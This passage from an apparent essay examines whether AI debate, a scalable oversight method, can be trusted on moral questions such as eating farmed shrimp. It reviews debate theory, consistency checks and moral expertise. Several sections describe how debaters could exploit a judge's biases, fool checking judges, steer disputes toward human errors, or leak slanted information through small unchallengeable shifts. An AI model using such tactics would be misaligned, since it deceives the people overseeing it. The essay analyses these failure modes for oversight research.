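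They deliberately made no assumption about which direction counts as moral progress. This keeps their own opinions out of the test, but it also means the test treats whatever values came later as correct. If people's values got worse in some century, an algorithm would be rewarded for predicting the decline. They also acknowledge that the texts have little cultural diversity and that the models reflect historical changes in values only to a limited extent.

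Other evidence also suggests that such models are rough stand-ins for people of the past. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) compares a modern model with one limited to what people knew in 1930. The two models took opposite sides on ten of twelve contested moral questions, but the direction of the difference matched old opinion surveys on only five of eight questions, about what coin flips would produce.

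Even with perfect historical judges, settled disputes may not resemble open ones. Perhaps the case against slavery won because it was unusually strong. Debate would then move judges the right way more often on old disputes than on current ones, and our estimate of $q$ would be too high for current ones. We also take the answer key from the winning side, to which we belong.

### Checking a substitute needs an answer key

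Researchers can find out whether a substitute tracks accuracy only where they can measure accuracy. He et al. report that models whose beliefs hardened more were less accurate on questions with known answers, such as forecasts of events that had since happened. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) reports a strong correlation between some consistency tests and the accuracy of forecasts. But using either test to certify moral debates assumes that its correlation with accuracy also holds in ethics, where nobody can measure it. Philosophers have similar doubts about whether anyone could check a claim to moral expertise.

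The results of Qiu, Carroll and Allen show that this assumption can fail badly. If they had tested peer prediction only on science, they would have found a correlation of 0.66 and might have expected a similar one in other subjects. They advise users to pick an expert model by trying several on tasks with known answers. A user with a moral question would have to decide which tasks are similar enough to it, and could reach opposite conclusions about whether to trust the score depending on whether they chose mathematics or general knowledge.

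Moral questions with an accepted answer help a little, because researchers could use them to check a substitute measure. They would still be assuming that a link found on easy moral questions also holds on contested ones. This seems more reasonable than generalizing directly from mathematics to euthanasia, but people agree on the easy questions partly because they need little argument to answer them.

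A researcher can object to a verdict that depends on who speaks first without assuming that consistency correlates with accuracy. A failed consistency test therefore means roughly the same thing in ethics as in forecasting. A passed test doesn't, because treating it as evidence of accuracy requires that much stronger assumption.

Any link between a substitute measure and accuracy may also weaken once developers train models on that measure. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained models to satisfy small judges that reasoned before scoring, the models also learned to fool the stronger judge meant to check them. Models rewarded for consistent moral verdicts could learn to give the same answer every time, most quickly by ignoring the debate.

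## Arguments for and against carrying the results over to moral questions

An optimist could argue that debate improves a judge's reasoning on any subject, so its benefits should carry over to ethics. A more cautious position is that the benefits carry over only to the factual parts of moral questions. A sceptic could reply that debate works because lies are hard to defend, and that mistaken moral views may be no harder to defend than correct ones. These positions are easier to compare on a single question, such as whether it is wrong to eat farmed shrimp.

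### The shrimp question in parts

Much of this question is factual. The answer depends partly on how farms keep and kill shrimp, whether shrimp can suffer, and whether farms raise fewer of them when someone stops buying. These questions could all have right answers, even though scientists haven't settled whether shrimp suffer. A further question is how much a shrimp's suffering matters compared with a person's enjoyment of a meal.

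One simple way to combine the parts is to estimate the suffering that a meal causes:

$$E = n\,p\,t\,w$$

Here $n$ is the number of extra shrimp that farms raise because of the meal, $p$ is the probability that shrimp can suffer, and $t$ is how many hours each would suffer. The weight $w$ is how much an hour of a shrimp's suffering counts compared with an hour of a person's.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that $n$ is 20, $p$ is 0.5 and $t$ is 10. The meal is then as bad as six minutes of human suffering if $w$ is 0.001, or ten hours if $w$ is 0.1. A debate that lowered $p$ to 0.25 would halve these figures to three minutes and five hours. Someone might accept three or six minutes of suffering for a good meal but not five or ten hours, so their verdict would depend on $w$ and not on the debate about $p$.

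Even $w$ is partly factual, since a shrimp's pain may be fainter than a person's. The moral part is whether equally strong pain counts equally whoever feels it. Using the formula at all is also a moral choice. Someone who thinks it is wrong to kill animals for food, even if the killing is painless, would reject the formula.

| Part of the question | Closest experiments | What they found |
|---|---|---|
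| How a farm keeps and kills its shrimp | Debates about a story the judge can't read | In two studies, human judges were ten points more accurate than with consultancy |
| Whether shrimp can suffer | Debates about COVID-19 claims, on which judges already had views | Accuracy rose by about seven points |
| How many shrimp a buyer's decision spares, and whether the judge's principles are consistent | Code and logic puzzles with nothing hidden | Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge and the judge checked its claims |
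| How much a shrimp's suffering counts | Debates on moral questions | Who won and who changed their mind, but not who was right |

### The case that debate improves reasoning on any subject

In *The reliable route from nonmoral evidence to moral conclusions*, Sinhababu gives one argument for the optimistic position. If a way of thinking mostly produces true beliefs about other subjects, that is evidence that it also does so in ethics, as long as people use the same way of thinking for both. Sinhababu compares this to Galileo's telescope, imagining a critic who objects that a telescope that works on distant ships might not work on the moons of Jupiter. Nobody could check this independently for centuries, but astronomers were right to trust the telescope because it works the same way wherever they point it.

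Sinhababu doesn't discuss AI debate, but the argument fits it well. A judge who notices that a debater has quoted a story out of context, or dodged an objection, could notice the same thing in a moral debate about shrimp. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell hope to find or train "superjudges", much as an earlier project found amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals. They distinguish skill at judging from expertise in a subject, which often fails to carry over to other subjects. They treat it as an open question whether skill at judging carries over, and say that if it doesn't, they would have little confidence in debate on questions without another source of truth.

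They also suggest that comparisons between forms of debate may carry over better than accuracy figures, such as a finding that one form is 90% accurate. This is plausible, but comparisons have so far given mixed results even on factual questions. Judges were more accurate with debate than without it when the debaters had an article the judges couldn't see, but debate made some of the same judges less accurate when nothing was hidden.

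The optimist's case is stronger if the correct answer is the one a judge would give after ideal reflection. Debate can supply some of what a real judge lacks, such as facts, objections and warnings about bias. For example, a debater could warn a judge that people often neglect the number of lives at stake. One study asked three groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 seabirds from dying in an oil spill, and the median offers were $80, $78 and $88. Sinhababu connects this to a more general mistake with large numbers, which is that people often place a million halfway between a thousand and a billion on a number line, when it should be very close to a thousand.

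If the same mistake explains both results, we have evidence from outside ethics that a common moral reaction is unreliable. A debater could point out that a judge is treating the deaths of 20,000 shrimp and 20 million shrimp as about equally bad, and the judge might well want to correct this. Sinhababu acknowledges that the psychological explanation needs more evidence.

A moral realist would also have to assume that reflection tends to lead people towards the moral facts, because a judge could reflect perfectly and still be wrong about how much shrimp matter. If moral questions have no right answers, debate could still correct a judge's factual mistakes and contradictions, but the optimist could claim nothing more.

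### Debate as an amplifier

The most serious objection to the optimistic position is Irving and Askell's own suggestion that debate may amplify the judge's existing abilities and biases. A judge who can check facts but doesn't know where to look would benefit from an honest debater's directions. But a judge with strong confirmation bias might accept misleading evidence and then refuse to hear why it is misleading. The best strategy with such a judge could be quite malicious, because the debater would win by exploiting the bias.

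A judge who loves eating shrimp may be glad to hear of a weak study suggesting that shrimp feel nothing. If this makes the judge hard to persuade otherwise, training will favour debaters who cite the study. Irving and colleagues expected strong debaters to try to influence a judge's bias towards what they already believe. They thought this would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to strengthen, and do harm otherwise. They also asked whether debate could talk people out of mistaken moral sentiments.

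Irving and Askell also warned that the ability a judge needs could vary widely between questions, so that even quite strong judges would fall short on many. If so, good results on science fiction stories show that people are good enough to judge debates about those stories, but not whether they are good enough to judge debates on moral questions about shrimp.

Sinhababu's argument has a similar limit. Eyesight's good record in daylight is no reason to trust it in the dark. In the debate experiments, how much the judge can check seems to matter most. Judges did well when they had verified quotations or programs they could test themselves. They would have much less to check in an argument about the value of $w$, so the optimist may be relying on results that don't carry over.

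### What the formal theory assumes

The mathematical argument for debate could apply to any subject, including ethics, but it assumes that the judge can settle the last small step of a dispute. When the debaters disagreed about how many primes there are, that step was to check whether a single number was prime. In a debate about shrimp, it might be a person's answer to a short moral question.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK's AI Security Institute, represents the person as a function

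$$H : X \to \Delta Y$$

that takes a question from the set $X$ and gives a probability for each possible answer in $Y$. Imagine a very long procedure, $M$, that answers a hard question by asking $H$ a huge number of easier ones. Nobody could afford to run $M$ in full, and debate is a shortcut to the answer it would give. The theory is about whether the shortcut works. It has to assume that $M$ would give a good answer in the first place, which it may not if people keep making the same mistake.

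In their model, Lechner and colleagues define the true answer as the one a debater can successfully defend to the judge against every possible reply. The same question can therefore have different true answers for different judges. This fits the view that the right answer to a moral question depends on a person's own reflective judgement, but it fits moral realism only if we also assume that the judge is right about ethics.

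This dependence on human judgement also matters outside ethics. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how success in debate could support an argument that an AI system is honest, given further assumptions about how developers train and use it. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* identifies systematic human error as a weakness in that argument.

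### Whether a basic moral judgement can be the last step

A judge can sometimes settle a step in an argument without understanding it. In an example from advanced mathematics that Irving and colleagues give, someone who doesn't know what a "free functor" is can still see from three agreed statements that a particular one must be unique. Parts of the shrimp debate could end this way. If both debaters agree that any animal that tends its wounds can suffer, and that shrimp tend their wounds, a judge who knows no biology can still infer that shrimp can suffer.

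Other lines of argument would end with a question such as whether a shrimp's pain matters less than equally strong pain in a dog. This question seems well suited to be the last step because it is short and most people can answer it without looking anything up, but their answers may still be wrong. If a judge makes a mistake when testing whether a number is prime, someone else can repeat the calculation and show them the error, whereas asking the judge about the shrimp and the dog again will probably just produce the same answer.

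How serious this is depends on what "correct" means. If moral statements only express attitudes, the judge can't be mistaken about the comparison, though the attitude they report might change by tomorrow. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of the psychology, found some evidence that people's moral judgements depend on irrelevant things, such as the order in which they read dilemmas. The evidence isn't strong, because the studies had little data and problems with their methods. If the effect is real, a debater could influence the judge's last answer by choosing which questions come before it.

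Disagreement between people is a further problem for realists. Sinhababu points out that when one way of thinking leads people to contradictory beliefs, some of those beliefs must be false. If it leads 60% of people to say that eating shrimp is fine and 40% to say that it is wrong, it is right at most 60% of the time on that question. People have disagreed about the treatment of animals throughout history, so a realist has reason to doubt basic judgements about shrimp. But if each person's right answer is the one they would reach on reflection, both groups could be right.

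The question may also be impossible to reduce to one small step. A debate usually follows a single line of argument, but a good answer may depend on weighing many considerations together. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly if the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they aren't sure it works in general. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a blog post about using AI for safety research, warns that debate has no good way to combine related pieces of evidence. Five behaviours that suggest shrimp feel pain would be much less convincing if they all came from the same reflex.

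### When people are wrong about a few things

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* explores the weaker assumption that people are wrong on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, but nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, defends a statement, and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob may replace the human's answers with his own on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument would survive that many human errors.

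A low human error rate on ordinary questions may not make debate reliable, because trained debaters choose which questions the judge has to answer. If people are wrong about 1% of a million everyday moral questions, a dishonest debater would want every dispute to end on one of those 10,000. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a similar danger in AI-written safety research, where training against human reviewers can leave mostly the mistakes those reviewers are least likely to catch.

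The rule may also be too strict to settle whether eating shrimp is wrong. A commenter on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* pointed out that the answers relevant to a particular question could be a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so Bob could replace all the relevant ones. Questions about shrimp suffering are presumably a tiny fraction of moral questions, so Alice would probably lose whether she argued that eating shrimp is wrong or that it is fine.

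It might be right for a debate about a moral question, such as whether to eat shrimp, to end without an answer. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward debaters who admit that they don't know and can justify it, and Irving and Askell wanted AI systems to notice when a question depends on a disagreement between people. A system could then choose an action that is reasonable whoever is right, or leave the decision to further human discussion, but the judge still wouldn't know whether to eat shrimp.

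The same commenter asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ for questions without known answers. The reply was that researchers could sometimes compare people's answers with those of larger teams with more expertise and time. Alternatively, they could raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops being useful and then lower it a little, though this "isn't amazing". A larger team would catch careless mistakes about shrimp, but not a prejudice that all its members share. Tuning $\varepsilon$ for usefulness doesn't measure how often people are wrong.

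### The case for trusting debate only on the facts

The cautious position avoids most of these problems because it doesn't use debate to settle the value of $w$. It also matches how people treat advice. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* describes John, who wants to give to whichever charity saves the most lives per dollar. He asks Stephanie, who works in the field, and donates to the one she names. Nobody would object to this, but most people would find it odd if John relied only on Stephanie's word to decide that eating meat is permissible.

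On the cautious view, a debate about farm records is like Stephanie's advice about charities in that it gives the judge facts to use with values they already hold. This view could also cover help with applying those values. In another example, John worries that he will mark a disruptive student's paper too harshly, so he asks Stephanie to suggest a grade. He already knows that he should grade the paper on its merits and only needs help doing so fairly. Debate might similarly help a judge who thinks unnecessary cruelty is wrong but makes convenient exceptions for seafood.

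This position is compatible with any of the three meanings of "correct", since the factual parts can have right answers whether or not the moral part does. A realist would add that debate might also help with the moral part, but that the experiments can't show whether it does.

A weakness of the cautious position is that people's values also influence what they believe about the facts. Sinhababu notes that false beliefs about the mental abilities of women and ethnic minorities have often served to justify treating them unequally. Someone who wants to keep eating shrimp has a similar motive to believe shrimp feel nothing. The judges in the story experiments had no such motive, so their ten-point gain may be a poor guide to how much debate would help even with the factual part of a moral question.

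Another weakness is that a debate about the facts can influence the moral verdict without containing a false statement. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can correctly show that it is, while choosing evidence that suggests the owners neglected it. The judge reaches the right verdict on safety, but the debater has also chosen what the judge learns about the owners, which wasn't part of the question.

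In their mathematical model, a debater reports a probability at each of $T$ steps, and the opponent can successfully challenge a report only if it is far enough off. The debater shifts every report slightly, by an amount $\Delta$, up or down depending on some hidden yes-or-no fact. If $\Delta$ is small enough, this hardly affects the debater's chance of winning. But the information about the hidden fact in the transcript grows at least in proportion to

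$$\min(1, \Delta^2 T)$$

so a long debate can reveal a lot through shifts too small to challenge. By this formula, halving the shift means that the debater needs four times as many steps to reveal as much.

The result measures how much information the judge receives, not whether that information changes the judge's mind, though it might. In a debate about whether shrimp can suffer, one debater could use only experiments that involve gruesome injuries, while another could use equally sound evidence from shrimp living peacefully in tanks. Both might prove the same point but leave the judge with very different feelings about eating shrimp.

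An opponent should help by supplying what the other side left out. Holland and colleagues also propose letting the opponent challenge a series of reports that all lean the same way, even if each is accurate enough alone. This makes small, persistent shifts easier to catch, but it gives the judge more work and requires a neutral value to compare the reports with. People may not agree on what a neutral selection of facts about shrimp would be.

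### The case that truth has no advantage in ethics

The sceptic's position is easiest to understand from a case in which debate works. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people argue about whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog. Alice, who is honest, says a small area is the cat's green eye. Bob says it's a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below that area, and Bob has to invent another story. Lying is hard because a lie has to fit with the rest of the picture.

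A debater may be able to defend a mistaken moral view without getting any facts wrong or contradicting themselves. For example, one debater could hold that all suffering counts equally and another that only human suffering counts, and both could describe shrimp farming accurately. Neither would have told a lie for the other to refute, so the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie wouldn't help the judge choose between them.

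The history of slavery offers support for this. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, discusses another philosopher's argument that most defences of slavery could be made logically consistent, and largely accepts it. But Sherman adds that slavery in the American South also depended on widespread falsehoods about race. Its defenders often had money at stake too, and we know financial interests distort judgement on other subjects.

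Even if a wrong moral view can be consistent, in practice it may depend more on false claims and self-interest than a right one does. Because an opponent can expose both, this would give moral truth an indirect advantage in debate, which is probably the best reply to the sceptic. It isn't clear how large the advantage is, or whether it exists in current disputes. Shrimp farmers have an obvious interest in one answer, but some campaigners have built their careers on the other. Even without false claims or judges with a stake in the outcome, people might still disagree about $w$.

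If moral questions have no right answers, the sceptic is correct about the moral part. If they have answers independent of what anyone thinks, the sceptic may be correct, because those answers needn't be persuasive. The sceptic's position is hardest to defend if "correct" means what the judge would conclude on reflection, because some set of considerations would then lead the judge to the right answer, and a good debater could present them. The sceptic can still object that the arguments that win a short debate may not be those that would persuade the judge after years of thought.

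### Recognising a moral expert

An AI debater that understood ethics better than its judge would be a kind of moral expert, and philosophers have long doubted that anyone could recognise one. We can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but according to the philosopher Sarah McGrath, whom Sherman quotes, ethics has no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy". The people who most need a moral expert's advice are also the least able to tell whether it is good. *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018) argues that expertise consists partly in knowing the best moral theory, which would be even harder for a layperson to verify.

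In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath describes a problem for moral realists. If there are moral facts, some people should be better than others at finding them, and relying on those people should seem as normal as asking a geographer where a city is. Yet it seems strange to adopt a moral belief just because someone else holds it.

One reply is that we can check moral advice by its results. If people's lives keep going better after they follow someone's advice, that person probably knows something about morality. This might work for advice about friendship or honesty. It wouldn't work well for advice about how to treat shrimp, because the shrimp would be the main beneficiaries, and we would already need to know whether their lives matter to judge the results.

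Sherman replies that we don't need to identify experts to find out who is more likely to be wrong. We can look for false beliefs, bad arguments and known biases, which we can recognise without settling the moral question. McGrath accepts that opponents of slavery could have used such evidence against its defenders, but asks whether the evidence clearly favours one side in any current dispute. For AI debate, this kind of evidence is more useful for rejecting bad debaters and judges than for choosing between good ones.

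*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a different explanation of why relying on John's friend Stephanie seems strange. If she has the same information as John and reasons equally well, she is no more likely to be right, so he has no reason to ignore his own judgement completely. That explanation may not apply to an AI that reasons much better than John, and it might be sensible for him to give its opinion more weight than his own. But the evidence that it reasons better would come mostly from subjects like mathematics and code, so John would have to accept the optimist's argument that good reasoning carries over to ethics.

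A judge in a debate also doesn't have to believe anyone without reasons. McGrath thinks part of what matters morally is doing the right thing because of what makes it right, and a judge who follows both arguments has a chance to understand why it is right. But Irving and colleagues designed debate mainly for training, so a user who asks the trained system about shrimp may get only its opening answer. Unless the user also reads a debate, they are in the same position as John when Stephanie tells him that eating meat is fine.
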